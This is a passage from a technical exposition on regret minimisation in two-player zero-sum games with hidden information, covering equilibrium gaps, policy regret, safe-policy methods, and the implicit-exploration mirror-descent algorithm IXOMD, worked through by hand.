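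Write $\mathfrak R_{\max}$ for the learner's regret and $\mathfrak R_{\min}$ for the opponent's, which is the learner's total payoff minus the total to which the opponent's best fixed policy would have held it. With $S=\sum_t V^{\mu^t,\nu^t}$, the two definitions become

$$\max_{\mu^\dagger}V^{\mu^\dagger,\bar\nu}=\frac{S+\mathfrak R_{\max}}{T},\qquad \min_{\nu^\dagger}V^{\bar\mu,\nu^\dagger}=\frac{S-\mathfrak R_{\min}}{T}.$$

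Subtracting one from the other removes $S$ and leaves

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\mu,\bar\nu)=\frac{\mathfrak R_{\max}+\mathfrak R_{\min}}{T}.$$

So $(\bar\mu,\bar\nu)$ is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, where $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the two regrets divided by $T$. Kozuno and colleagues call this a folklore theorem and prove it in an appendix.

The result is an equality, and it holds however the players chose their policies. One player's regret can be negative, since a player who changes policy at the right moments can earn more than any fixed policy would, but the sum of the two players' regrets cannot be. The theorem also guarantees that $\bar\mu$ earns at least $v-\varepsilon$ against every opponent, because the left-hand maximum is at least $v$. The learner can therefore stop learning after episode $T$ and play $\bar\mu$ against new opponents.

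The theorem applies only to the average policies. The policies in use at episode $T$ may be far from any equilibrium. A later section covers algorithms that avoid averaging.

### From regret to a number of episodes

Suppose the learner's regret is at most $\sqrt{C_1T}$ and the opponent's at most $\sqrt{C_2T}$. The gap is then at most $(\sqrt{C_1}+\sqrt{C_2})/\sqrt T$, which is no larger than $\varepsilon$ as soon as

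$$T\ge\frac{(\sqrt{C_1}+\sqrt{C_2})^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $2(C_1+C_2)/\varepsilon^2$, so with regret of order $\sqrt{CT}$, order $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. Each extra decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many episodes. Since no algorithm can get worst-case regret below order $\sqrt T$, this argument cannot give a better general dependence on $\varepsilon$.

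The constant $C$ depends on the algorithm and the size of the game. It grows like $X^2A$ for the algorithm of Kozuno and colleagues, and like $XA$ for the best algorithm of Bai and colleagues. In Kuhn poker, $X^2A$ is 72 and $XA$ is 12 for each player. If we ignore logarithms, powers of $H$ and numerical constants, reaching $\varepsilon=0.01$ takes about 2.9 million episodes with the first algorithm and 480,000 with the second.

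If each player's regret bound fails with probability at most $\delta/2$, both hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the number of episodes depends on $\delta$ only through a logarithm. If the bounds hold only in expectation, Markov's inequality still gives a guarantee with probability at least $1-\delta$, but the expected gap has to be as small as $\varepsilon\delta$. This multiplies the number of episodes by $1/\delta^2$, which is 10,000 for $\delta=0.01$. A bound on the pseudo-regret is not enough, because the best responses in the gap depend on how play actually went.

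### Why the average has to use the sequence form

Averaging the action probabilities at each infoset separately gives the wrong policy. In the tree with five infosets, suppose the learner used two policies for one episode each. The first plays R with probability 0.9 and always plays a at $x_3$. The second plays R with probability 0.1 and never plays a at $x_3$.

| | $\mu(x_1,\mathrm R)$ | $\mu(x_3,\mathrm a)$ | Probability of a at $x_3$ |
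|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Other policy | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average in sequence form | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 |
| Average at the infoset | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For example, suppose R always leads to $x_3$, where a has a loss of 0 and b a loss of 1, and both actions at $x_2$ have a loss of 1/2. The two policies lose 0.05 and 0.55, or 0.3 on average. The sequence-form average also loses 0.3 ($0.5\times0.1$ after R plus $0.5\times0.5$ after L), but the infoset average loses 0.5. We can't infer anything about the infoset average from the regrets of the two original policies, so the theorem does not apply to it.

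The correct action probability at an infoset $x$ with parent $(x',a')$ is

$$\bar\mu_h(a\mid x)=\frac{\sum_t\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a)}{\sum_t\mu^t_{1:h-1}(x',a')},$$

with any probabilities allowed where the denominator is zero. Each episode's policy counts in proportion to its own probability of playing towards $x$. This is the ratio from Kuhn's theorem, applied to a player who draws one of the $T$ policies at random before an episode and follows it throughout. A learner with enough memory could do exactly that and skip the averaging.

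Computing the average naively means updating all $A_{\mathcal X}$ running totals after every episode, because a change of policy near the root alters the products everywhere below it. Kozuno and colleagues avoid this by changing the policy only at infosets the learner visits. Between two visits to $x_3$, the probabilities there stay the same, so the totals at $x_3$ grow in fixed proportion to the total for R. If the total for R has risen from 40 to 46 since the last visit and the learner plays a at $x_3$ with probability 0.7, the learner adds $6\times0.7=4.2$ to the total for a and 1.8 to the total for b. The total for R is already up to date, since the learner passed through $x_1$ to reach $x_3$. Each episode takes time of order $HA$, and one pass through the visited infosets at the end brings the remaining totals up to date.

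### When the opponent would have reacted

Both guarantees take the opponent's policies as they were. Policy regret, introduced earlier, asks what a fixed policy would have earned if the learner had used it from the start. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, describe the opponent by a rule $f_t$ that turns the learner's policies so far into the opponent's policy for episode $t$. The policy regret is then

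$$\max_{\mu}\sum_{t=1}^{T}V^{\mu,\,f_t(\mu,\dots,\mu)}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}V^{\mu^t,\,f_t(\mu^1,\dots,\mu^t)}.$$

By the value guarantee, the learner in a zero-sum game earns at least $Tv-\mathfrak R^T$. Its policy regret can therefore exceed its ordinary regret only if some fixed policy would have earned more than $v$ per episode, which requires the opponent to play badly against that policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora give the example of an opponent that always plays a best response to the learner's current policy. The benchmark for policy regret is then exactly $Tv$, so low ordinary regret implies low policy regret.

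An opponent can, however, make its bad play depend on something the learner cannot know. In matching pennies, suppose the learner opens with heads with probability $p\ge1/2$ (otherwise swap heads and tails). If the learner opens with heads, the opponent tosses a fair coin in every later episode, and nothing the learner does can change that. If it opens with tails, the opponent shows tails forever. Always playing tails would have won nearly every episode, while the learner wins at most about a fraction $1-p/2$ of them on average, so its policy regret is at least about $T/4$. This is a zero-sum version of the earlier example by Arora, Dekel and Tewari.

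A learner sometimes cannot keep both kinds of regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs an adversary that sets payoffs according to the learner's last two actions. If they differ, the learner gets 0 whatever it does next. If they agree, repeating the action earns 1/2 and switching earns 1. A learner that never switches earns 1/2 per round, which is the best possible in the long run. But its ordinary regret is about $T/2$, because another action would have earned 1 in every round. A learner can have low ordinary regret only by earning almost nothing, which makes its policy regret linear in $T$.

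They also show that this conflict disappears in matrix games (games where each player takes a single action) if both players use stable low-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last $m$ actions shifts its strategy only slightly. Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandit feedback, is stable, and two players using it have policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ for a fixed $m$. The comparison accounts for the other player's reaction to the last $m$ rounds only, so it does not cover an opponent who retaliates forever.

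Against an opponent with a memory of $m$ rounds, a learner can also repeat each action for a block of $\tau$ rounds and treat the block as one round. Arora and colleagues prove that actions from earlier blocks then affect only the first $m$ rounds of each block. If the underlying algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T$, the policy regret is of order $\sqrt{T\tau}+mT/\tau$. Blocks of length $T^{1/3}$ balance the two terms and give policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$, the best possible rate for bandit feedback.

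For games with several steps, Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume that the learner sees the full state and the opponent's actions. Limiting the opponent's memory is not enough to prevent policy regret from growing exponentially with $H$ in these games. They prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{T(SA)^H}$, where $S$ is the number of states, even against an oblivious opponent, for which policy regret and ordinary regret coincide. Many histories can lead to the same state in their model, and writing such a game as a tree takes about $(SA)^H$ actions in total, so the bound is consistent with the $\sqrt{A_{\mathcal X}T}$ rate for tree games. They obtain policy regret of order $\sqrt T$, with a polynomial dependence on the size of the game, if the opponent has a limited memory, uses the same response rule in every episode and responds similarly to similar policies. Arora's 2026 result for hidden information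 needs similar conditions.

### Comparing with the value instead of the best policy

Another line of work makes the benchmark easier in order to get below $\sqrt T$. The Nash regret is $Tv$ minus the learner's expected total payoff. The value guarantee above shows that it never exceeds the expected regret. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, lower the benchmark further, to the pure-strategy maximin value

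$$v_{\mathrm{pure}}=\max_i\min_j u(i,j),$$

where $u(i,j)$ is the learner's expected payoff when it plays $i$ and the opponent plays $j$. This is the most that a learner can guarantee without randomising. In matching pennies $v_{\mathrm{pure}}=0$, while $v=1/2$. The two coincide whenever the game has a pure equilibrium, in which neither player randomises. The shortfall from $Tv_{\mathrm{pure}}$ is the pure-strategy maximin regret.

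They study two kinds of feedback. An uninformed learner sees only its own reward, as in the rest of this subject. An informed learner also sees which action the opponent took. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, uses informed feedback too, but keeps $v$ as the benchmark. All the bounds below hold against an adaptive adversary, for games with a single action per player:

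| Result | Benchmark | Feedback | Which games | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and colleagues | $v_{\mathrm{pure}}$ | Uninformed | Strict pure equilibrium | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i\frac{\log T}{g_i}$ |
| Ito and colleagues | $v_{\mathrm{pure}}$ | Uninformed | No pure equilibrium | $A/(v-v_{\mathrm{pure}})$ |
| Ito and colleagues | $v_{\mathrm{pure}}$ | Informed | All | $\sum\bigl(\Delta_{ij}+\frac{\log T}{\Delta_{ij}}\bigr)$ |
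| Zhang | $v$ | Informed | All | $C\log^2T$ |

A pure equilibrium is strict if every deviation makes the deviating player worse off. The learner loses $g_i$ by deviating to action $i$, and $d$ is the least the opponent can lose by deviating. In the third row, $\Delta_{ij}=v_{\mathrm{pure}}-u(i,j)$, and the sum is over pairs with $\Delta_{ij}>0$. Zhang's constant $C$ may depend on the payoff matrix in any way.

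The bound for games without a pure equilibrium does not grow with $T$, because ordinary regret is at most of order $\sqrt{AT}$ while the benchmark is $(v-v_{\mathrm{pure}})T$ below the value. The linear term exceeds the square-root term once $T$ is large enough, so the same holds for any algorithm with that regret bound.

The product $d\,g$ in the bound for strict equilibria is unavoidable. With two actions each, Ito and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\min\{1/(dg),\sqrt T\}$ for uninformed learners. In their construction, the learner's equilibrium action gives 0 or $d$, depending on the opponent's action, and its other action gives $-g$ or $1-g$. The opponent deviates from its equilibrium action with probability $g-12dg$, so the learner's equilibrium action averages about $dg$ per round and the other one $-12dg$. The learner needs about $1/(dg)^2$ rounds of noisy rewards to tell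 them apart, and until then its regret grows by about $dg$ per round. An adversary is harder to face than another learner, because the regret bound in self-play has $1/g+1/d$ in place of $1/(dg)$. With both gaps equal to 0.1, that is 20 instead of 100.

If a pure equilibrium exists but is not strict, an uninformed learner cannot avoid a shortfall of order $\sqrt T$. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives 0 or $-1$. An opponent that chooses the $-1$ with probability $1/\sqrt T$ makes the two actions too similar for the learner to tell apart in $T$ rounds.

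Seeing the opponent's actions helps because it lets the learner estimate the whole payoff matrix. The informed algorithm of Ito and colleagues keeps an optimistic estimate of every entry and plays the action with the highest worst-case payoff under these estimates. Reaching $v$ is harder, because the opponent chooses which columns of the matrix the learner sees. A learner that plays the equilibrium of its estimated matrix can fall short by order $\sqrt T$ even in a game with two actions each, since the opponent can repeatedly exploit the same estimation error. Zhang's algorithm shifts its strategy slightly after each of the opponent's actions. To exploit an error, the opponent has to favor some columns over others, and the shifts earn extra payoff from this imbalance, which offsets the loss from the error.

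These results do not carry over easily to games with several steps. Ito and colleagues extend their results to bilinear games, and a tree game is bilinear in the players' sequence-form strategies. But one term of their bound for the uninformed learner grows with the number of complete plans, and their informed learner would have to see the opponent's complete plan, including its choices at infosets that the episode never reached. Strict equilibria are also rare in tree games. If the opponent's equilibrium play never leads to one of the learner's infosets, the learner can usually change its action there without lowering its payoff.

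A weaker benchmark also loses both uses of regret described above. A learner that plays $\mu^\star$ forever has no Nash regret, but it may win nothing from a weak opponent. The Nash regrets of the two players always add up to zero, so they contain no information about the gap. If the learner in matching pennies always shows heads while the opponent alternates, both players have zero Nash regret over an even number of episodes, although the learner's policy is as exploitable as possible.

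In self-play, ordinary regret can be smaller in favourable games. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives bounds of $c_1\log T+\sqrt{c_2T}$ for matrix games, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the game.

### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

A player who already knows an equilibrium policy can play it without risking anything relative to $v$, but may then fail to exploit a weak opponent. A low-regret algorithm exploits the opponent but may first fall $\sqrt T$ behind. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner with bandit feedback can get most of both benefits. Given a safe policy $\mu^c$ that plays every action with probability at least $\delta$ (not a failure probability here), its algorithm for matrix games has an expected regret of at most 1 relative to $\mu^c$, and at most order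 $\delta^{-1}\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, relative to the best fixed policy. If $\mu^c$ is an equilibrium policy, the learner's expected total is at least $Tv-1$.

In each episode the learner plays a mixture, with weight $\alpha$ on a low-regret algorithm and $1-\alpha$ on $\mu^c$. It starts with $\alpha=1/R$, where $R$ is a bound of order $\delta^{-1}\sqrt T$ on the algorithm's regret. When some other policy would have beaten $\mu^c$ by more than $2R$ on the estimated losses, the learner doubles $\alpha$ and restarts the algorithm. In phase $k$ it can lose at most $2^{k-1}$ relative to $\mu^c$, by its own estimates, and the phase ends only once it has gained at least $2^{k-1}$. If play stops in phase 4, the earlier phases have gained at least $1+2+4=7$ and the current one has lost at most 8, so the net loss is at most 1. Once $\alpha$ reaches 1, the learner runs the low-regret algorithm alone,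 and the gains from earlier phases cover its regret up to a constant.

The condition on $\delta$ is needed because the learner relies on $\mu^c$ to explore. If $\mu^c$ tries every action regularly, the learner can gather information about all of them without doing worse than $\mu^c$. If the safe policy always takes the same action, trying any other action could add to the regret relative to that policy, and Lattimore proved in 2015 that constant regret relative to such a policy rules out sublinear regret relative to the others. Müller and colleagues also prove a lower bound whose main term is $\sqrt{T/\delta}$, so some dependence on $\delta$ is unavoidable.

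Unlike the results for the pure-strategy maximin value, this result covers multi-step games with hidden information and perfect recall, and it needs only trajectory feedback. The regret relative to $\mu^c$ is still at most 1, and the other bound becomes $\delta^{-1}\sqrt{XH^3T}$, up to logarithms. But $\delta$ is now the smallest entry in the sequence form of $\mu^c$, which shrinks quickly as the game gets deeper. If a player makes ten decisions in a row, each between two actions, even the uniform policy has $\delta=2^{-10}$, so the factor $\delta^{-1}$ multiplies the bound by about a thousand.

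Equilibrium policies often have $\delta=0$, as in Kuhn poker, where some actions are never worth taking. The learner can then restrict itself to the actions that its safe policy uses, which preserves the floor but means that it competes only with the best policy built from those actions. Müller and colleagues tested this in a symmetrised Kuhn poker with a value of zero, over 1,000 rounds with five repetitions. One opponent was the player from the earlier example that always bets the Jack. The equilibrium policy won nothing from it. Mirror descent, the low-regret method that the next section explains, lost money at first and then began to win. The combined algorithm avoided these early losses by staying close to the equilibrium policy's result, and later won at about the same rate as mirror descent. Against an opponent that played uniformly at random in a fifth of the rounds and its equilibrium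 policy otherwise, the combined algorithm did only slightly better than the equilibrium policy.

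## Learning from single episodes with mirror descent

The learner sees only one path through its tree per episode, never the loss vectors that determine its regret. Kozuno and colleagues' algorithm, implicit exploration online mirror descent (IXOMD), estimates the whole loss vector from that path after every episode. It then moves the policy slightly away from the actions with a high estimated loss.

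### Estimating the loss vector from one path

The simplest estimate divides each observed loss by the learner's own probability of making the choices that led to it:

$$\hat\ell^t(x,a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1-r_h^t}{\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a)}&\text{if the learner visited }x\text{ and played }a,\\[1.5ex]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Statisticians call this importance weighting. When the learner tries an action it rarely plays, the result gets a large weight, which makes up for the episodes in which the estimate was zero.

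The learner visits $x$ and plays $a$ with probability $p^{\nu^t}_{1:h}(x)\,\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a)$. Dividing by $\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a)$ cancels the learner's factor, so the estimate of $\ell^t(x,a)$ is unbiased. The learner doesn't need to know $p^{\nu^t}_{1:h}(x)$, because this factor already affects how often the learner reaches $x$.

In the first episode of the earlier example, R led to $x_3$ half the time and action a had an average loss of 0.8 there. A uniform learner reaches $x_3$ and plays a with probability 0.125. When it does, it multiplies the loss it sees by four, because its own probability of playing R and then a is 0.25. The average estimate is $0.125\times0.8\times4=0.4$, the correct entry of the loss vector.

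However, single estimates can be huge. If the learner makes ten binary choices in a row, the uniform policy gives each final action a sequence-form entry of $2^{-10}$, so the weight is 1,024. Suppose such an action always has a loss of 1 and reaching it depends only on the learner's choices. The estimate is then 1,024 with probability 1/1,024 and zero otherwise. Its mean is the true loss of 1, but its variance is 1,023. If the learner's policy plays some of these actions less often, their weights are even larger.

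### Why a good average is not enough

Large estimates have little effect on the expected regret, but they can make the regret very high in individual runs. The bandit algorithm Exp3 shows this in a game with a single decision. It adds up the estimated losses of each action and plays the action with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta\times\text{total}}$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. As Neu (2015) notes in *Explore no more*, Exp3 with unbiased estimates has a pseudo-regret of at most $\sqrt{2TK\log K}$ over $T$ rounds with $K$ actions.

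Suppose there are two actions. Action 1 has a loss of 0 in the first half of the $T$ rounds and 1 in the second half. Action 2 has a loss of $\alpha$ in the first half and 0 in the second, where $\alpha$ is between 1/4 and 1/2. The best fixed action is action 2, with a total loss of $\alpha T/2$.

During the first half, Exp3 plays action 2 less and less. Suppose its probability has fallen to $1/(8T)$ and the learner tries it once more. This observation adds $8\alpha T$, which is at least $2T$, to the estimated loss of action 2. The estimated loss of action 1 grows by only about $T/2$ in the whole second half, so the learner never goes back to action 2. Its total loss is $T/2$, and its regret is at least $T/4$. Such a late trial is unlikely, but its probability doesn't shrink as $T$ grows. For a suitable $\alpha$ and large $T$, this happens in at least about one run in 65.

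The bound on the expected regret still holds because other runs have negative regret. In most runs, the learner stops trying action 2 early and underestimates that action's loss. It then switches to action 2 soon after the halfway point and ends up with a smaller loss than either fixed action. The bound only limits the average over runs, so someone who plays the game once can still have very large regret.

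The older remedy was to play uniformly at random, typically in about $\sqrt{KT}$ rounds, so that no probability gets too small. Neu points out that this hurts when many actions are bad, because the learner keeps playing them long after finding a good one.

### Implicit exploration

Implicit exploration (IX) changes the estimate and leaves the policy alone. Kocák and colleagues introduced it in 2014 for a related bandit problem, and Neu showed that it gives high-probability bounds. IXOMD applies it to every step of the path:

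$$\tilde\ell^t(x,a)=\frac{1-r_h^t}{\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a)+\gamma}\quad\text{if the learner visited }x\text{ and played }a,$$

and zero otherwise, where $\gamma$ is a small positive constant. No estimate can now exceed $1/\gamma$. In the example with ten binary choices, $\gamma=0.01$ cuts the weight from 1,024 to about 91 and the variance from 1,023 to about 8.

In return, the estimate is too low on average. Its mean is $\ell^t(x,a)$ times $\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a)/(\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a)+\gamma)$, which in the same example is 9% of the true loss. The bias is negligible for actions the learner plays often. Rarely played actions look better than they are, so the learner tries them more often than it would with unbiased estimates. The method is called implicit exploration because it encourages exploration without deliberately adding random play.

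The following lemma makes the estimates useful for high-probability bounds. For any single pair $(x,a)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\tilde\ell^t(x,a)-\ell^t(x,a)\bigr)\le\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side contains neither $T$ nor the learner's probabilities. With $\gamma=0.01$ and $\delta=0.01$ it is about 230, so even after a million episodes the estimated total exceeds the true total by at most about 230 with 99% probability. Over the same number of episodes, the unbiased estimate in the ten-choice example would have a standard deviation of about 32,000. The lemma limits only overestimation, and the IX total may well be far too low.

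The proof is short. Write $\hat\ell$ for the unbiased estimate of the same entry. Because losses are at most 1, a little algebra and the inequality $z/(1+z/2)\le\log(1+z)$ give

$$\tilde\ell^t(x,a)\le\frac{1}{2\gamma}\log\bigl(1+2\gamma\,\hat\ell^t(x,a)\bigr).$$

Multiplying by $2\gamma$ and taking exponentials turns the right-hand side into $1+2\gamma\hat\ell^t(x,a)$. Its mean is $1+2\gamma\ell^t(x,a)$, which is at most $e^{2\gamma\ell^t(x,a)}$. Therefore $\exp(2\gamma(\tilde\ell^t-\ell^t))$ has a mean of at most 1 in every episode, whatever happened before, and so does the product over all episodes. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms gives the lemma.

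The same argument works for weighted sums over all the pairs at one step, as long as the weights lie between 0 and $2\gamma$ and are fixed before the episode. The learner visits only one of these pairs per episode, so at most one of their estimates is nonzero.

For a game with a single decision, Neu's version of Exp3 with IX estimates has a high-probability regret bound with leading term $2\sqrt{2KT\log K}$, only twice the bound on the pseudo-regret of ordinary Exp3.

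### Mirror descent and dilated entropy

The learner also needs a rule for turning estimates into policies. Switching to the best policy for the latest estimate would be a mistake, since that estimate is zero everywhere off the path. Online mirror descent makes a compromise between a low estimated loss and staying close to the current policy:

$$\mu^{t+1}=\arg\min_{\mu}\Bigl\{\eta\,\langle\mu,\tilde\ell^t\rangle+D(\mu\,\|\,\mu^t)\Bigr\}.$$

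The minimum is over all sequence forms, $D$ measures the distance between two policies, and a larger learning rate $\eta$ allows bigger steps.

The distance comes from a convex function $\Phi$, called the regulariser. $D(\mu\|\mu')$, known as a Bregman divergence, is the height of $\Phi$ at $\mu$ above the tangent to $\Phi$ at $\mu'$. If $\Phi$ is half the squared length of $\mu$, mirror descent becomes gradient descent with a projection back onto the polytope after each step. If the player has only one decision and $\Phi$ is the negative entropy $\sum_a\mu(a)\log\mu(a)$, then $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a\mu(a)\log(\mu(a)/\mu'(a))$, and mirror descent gives the Exp3 update.

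A projection onto the polytope of sequence forms would generally involve the whole tree in every episode. In *Smoothing Techniques for Computing Nash Equilibria of Sequential Games* (2010), Hoda, Gilpin and colleagues found regularisers that suit this polytope. They wanted to compute equilibria of known games, and their method handled games more than ten thousand times larger than earlier approaches could. Their construction, called dilation, multiplies each infoset's regulariser by the policy's own probability of playing towards that infoset.

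With entropy at every infoset, the result is the dilated entropy. IXOMD uses the version with equal weights, which Kozuno and colleagues take from a 2015 paper by Kroer and colleagues:

$$\Phi(\mu)=\sum_{x,a}\mu_{1:h}(x,a)\log\mu_h(a\mid x),\qquad D(\mu\|\mu')=\sum_{x}\mu_{1:h-1}(x',a')\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mu_h(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\mu'_h(\cdot\mid x)\bigr),$$

where $(x',a')$ is the parent of $x$ and the factor $\mu_{1:h-1}(x',a')$ is 1 at the first step. A change of policy at an infoset that the learner hardly ever plays towards therefore adds little to the distance.

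### The update, from the last step to the first

Dilated entropy allows the learner to solve the minimisation exactly, one infoset at a time. Away from the path, the estimated losses are zero, so the best choice is to leave the action probabilities as they are. On the path, the learner starts at the last step and works backwards. Write $\mu_h$ for the probability with which it played its action $a_h$ at $x_h$, and $\tilde\ell_h$ for the estimated loss there. Starting from $Z_{H+1}=1$, it computes

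$$Z_h=1-\mu_h+\mu_h\,e^{-\eta\tilde\ell_h}Z_{h+1}$$

for $h=H,\dots,1$. The new probabilities at $x_h$ are

$$\mu^{t+1}_h(a\mid x_h)=\begin{cases}\mu^t_h(a\mid x_h)\,e^{-\eta\tilde\ell_h}Z_{h+1}/Z_h&\text{for the action it played},\\[0.5ex]\mu^t_h(a\mid x_h)/Z_h&\text{for every other action.}\end{cases}$$

So the learner shrinks the probability of the action it played and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The shrinking factor has two parts, one from the loss at this step and the other, $Z_{h+1}$, from the losses later in the episode. $Z_{h+1}$ shrinks the probability less than those later losses alone would, because the learner will also adjust its policy at the later infosets.

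The update touches at most $H$ infosets with $A$ actions each, so it takes time of order $HA$ per episode, however large the tree is.

Since losses are never negative, an update can never raise the probability of an action the learner just played. An episode with no loss at any step leaves the policy unchanged. Good actions become more likely only because bad ones lose more probability when the learner tries them.

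We can also describe the update in terms of complete plans. A learner could keep a weight for every plan and, after each episode, multiply it by $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$, where the loss is the plan's estimated loss in that episode. This is the Exp3 rule with plans as the actions. *Efficient Phi-Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games via Online Mirror Descent* proves that mirror descent with equally weighted dilated entropy produces the same play. $Z_1$ is the average factor by which the weights shrink. IXOMD produces this play without listing the plans.

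IXOMD also learns far more from each episode than Exp3 would with one loss estimate per plan. The version of the five-infoset tree where R leads to 30 infosets has over a billion plans, and the Exp3 bound grows with the square root of that number. The IXOMD bound grows with the square root of $X^2A$, and in this tree $X^2A = 2{,}048$.

### One update by hand

In the earlier tree with five infosets, the learner starts with the uniform policy and uses $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$. In the first episode it plays R, arrives at $x_3$, plays a and suffers a loss of 1. As before, the first step has no loss.

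The sequence-form entry for a at $x_3$ is 0.25, so the estimated loss is $1/(0.25+0.05)=3.33$. The shrinking factor at $x_3$ is $e^{-0.333}=0.717$, which gives

$$Z_2=0.5+0.5\times0.717=0.858,\qquad \mu^2(\mathrm a\mid x_3)=\frac{0.5\times0.717}{0.858}=0.417.$$

At $x_1$ there is no loss, so the only shrinking factor is $Z_2$:

$$Z_1=0.5+0.5\times0.858=0.929,\qquad \mu^2(\mathrm R\mid x_1)=\frac{0.5\times0.858}{0.929}=0.462.$$

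The policies at $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ do not change.

| Infoset and action | Action probability before | After | Sequence form before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, R | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.5 | 0.462 |
| $x_3$, a | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.193 |
| $x_3$, b | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.25 | 0.269 |
| $x_4$, a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.231 |
| $x_2$, a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.269 |

The learner now plays R less often, so the pair $(x_4,\mathrm a)$ loses weight in the sequence form even though the learner has learned nothing about $x_4$. The pair $(x_3,\mathrm b)$ gains exactly as much as $(x_2,\mathrm a)$. Only the plans with both R and "a at $x_3$" did badly, and all the others gained in equal proportion.

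Suppose the learner plays L in the second episode, then action a at $x_2$, for a loss of 1/2. The estimated loss is $0.5/(0.269+0.05)=1.57$. The probability of a at $x_2$ falls to 0.461, and that of L falls from 0.538 to 0.519. The probability of R goes back up to 0.481, even though playing R has not led to a good result.

### The regret bound

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of IXOMD is at most

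$$X\Bigl(\gamma AT+\frac{\iota}{2\gamma}\Bigr)+X\Bigl(\eta AHT+\frac{\log A}{\eta}\Bigr)+\frac{\eta\iota H^2}{2\gamma}+H\sqrt{2\iota T},\qquad \iota=\log\frac{3XA}{\delta}.$$

Kozuno and colleagues derive it by replacing the true losses with estimates and keeping track of the difference. For any comparison policy $\mu^\dagger$, the regret relative to it is

$$\underbrace{\sum_t\langle\mu^t,\ell^t-\tilde\ell^t\rangle}_{\text{bias on the learner's loss}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\langle\mu^\dagger,\tilde\ell^t-\ell^t\rangle}_{\text{bias on the comparison's loss}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\langle\mu^t-\mu^\dagger,\tilde\ell^t\rangle}_{\text{mirror descent}}.$$

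The estimates understate the learner's own loss. Part of this gap is random noise. The estimated loss $\langle\mu^t,\tilde\ell^t\rangle$ never exceeds $H$, because a factor $\mu^t_{1:h}$ cancels each large weight $1/(\mu^t_{1:h}+\gamma)$. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality for bounded random terms therefore limits the total noise to $H\sqrt{2T\iota}$. The rest of the gap is the deliberate bias of the IX estimates. Each of the $XA$ entries of the loss vector contributes at most $\gamma$ per episode, so the bias is at most $\gamma TXA$ over $T$ episodes.

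The estimates could overstate the comparison policy's loss. No factor cancels the large weights here, because $\mu^\dagger$ may put a lot of probability on actions that the learner almost never plays. The IX lemma, applied to each of the $XA$ pairs with failure probability $\delta/(3XA)$, shows that no estimated total exceeds the true total by more than $\iota/(2\gamma)$. The sequence-form entries of $\mu^\dagger$ add up to at most 1 at each infoset, so the bias is at most $X\iota/(2\gamma)$. Since the lemma covers all pairs at once, this bound holds simultaneously for every $\mu^\dagger$, including the best policy in hindsight.

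What remains is the regret that mirror descent would have if the estimates were the true losses. The update formula implies that, for every policy $\mu$,

$$D(\mu\|\mu^{t+1})-D(\mu\|\mu^t)=\eta\langle\mu,\tilde\ell^t\rangle+\log Z^t_1.$$

Writing this down once for $\mu^\dagger$ and once for $\mu^t$, and subtracting, eliminates $\log Z_1^t$:

$$\eta\langle\mu^t-\mu^\dagger,\tilde\ell^t\rangle=D(\mu^\dagger\|\mu^t)-D(\mu^\dagger\|\mu^{t+1})+D(\mu^t\|\mu^{t+1}).$$

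If the learner did worse than $\mu^\dagger$ on the estimated losses, then either it moved closer to $\mu^\dagger$ or its policy changed a lot. The distance to $\mu^\dagger$ can't fall below zero, so over all episodes the first two terms on the right sum to at most the starting distance $D(\mu^\dagger\|\mu^1)$. This is at most $X\log A$ because the learner starts from the uniform policy.

To bound the movement $D(\mu^t\|\mu^{t+1})$, Kozuno and colleagues write $Z^t_1$ as an average of $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$ over randomly drawn choices along the path, much like the average over plans above. The inequality $e^{-z}\le1-z+z^2$ then cancels the terms of order $\eta$ and leaves

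$$D(\mu^t\|\mu^{t+1})\le\eta^2H\sum_h\mu^t_{1:h}\,\tilde\ell_h^2\le\eta^2H\sum_h\tilde\ell_h.$$

In the worked update, the policy moved by a distance of 0.0098, and this bound allows up to 0.067. Applying the IX lemma again replaces the sum of the estimated losses with the sum of the true losses, which is at most $XA$ per episode. Dividing by $\eta$ then gives the terms $\eta HTXA$ and $\eta H^2\iota/(2\gamma)$ in the theorem.

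The constants $\gamma=\sqrt{\iota/(2TA)}$ and $\eta=\sqrt{\log A/(HAT)}$ balance the terms:

| Source of the regret | Bound | Order after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the learner's estimated loss | $H\sqrt{2T\iota}$ | $H\sqrt{T\iota}$ |
| Bias on the learner's loss | $\gamma TXA$ | $X\sqrt{AT\iota}$ |
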